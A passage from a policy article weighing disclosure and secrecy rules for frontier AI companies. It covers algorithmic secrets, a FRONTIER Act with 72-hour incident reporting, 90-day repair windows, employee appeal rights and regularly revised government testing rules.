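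Experts would disagree most about algorithmic secrets. If Ord is right about how quickly such secrets leak, a restriction of more than two years might burden researchers without stopping anyone. Barnett and Scher would probably want longer limits on methods that reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous AI. Fist and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, believe most leading American and Chinese companies already understand the general technical trends. They want companies to voluntarily publish much more about these trends, except for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack.

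Secrecy rules should treat test details and conclusions separately, because a company can report that a model designs working cyberattacks without publishing one. In unusual cases, the risk that such a report will spur on a rival could justify delaying it briefly, but not withholding it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to publish how they review risks before using a model internally, but to send summaries of those risks confidentially to the Commerce Department. The usual argument for confidentiality is that it makes companies more candid. An evaluator embedded in the company would weaken that argument, because the government would no longer depend entirely on what the company chose to write.

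The 72 hours for incidents also come from the FRONTIER Act. Ninety days is how long many security researchers give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. For repairs that take longer, the company could ask the regulator for more time, but it would have to describe the unfinished repair. The regulator would publish the number of incidents every quarter, including those still under repair. Employees need a right of appeal because whistleblower laws often cover only illegal or very dangerous conduct, and a company may simply have classed an awkward incident as unimportant.

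The last row would meet the strongest resistance from the White House, which has refused to publish its own framework. Even if the tests stayed classified, as De Mooy suggests, officials might object that AI is changing so fast that fixed rules would be outdated within months. An agency could revise the rules every six months and publish each version, with a short emergency procedure for new dangers. Developers would have to put up with frequent changes, but they could read each version.
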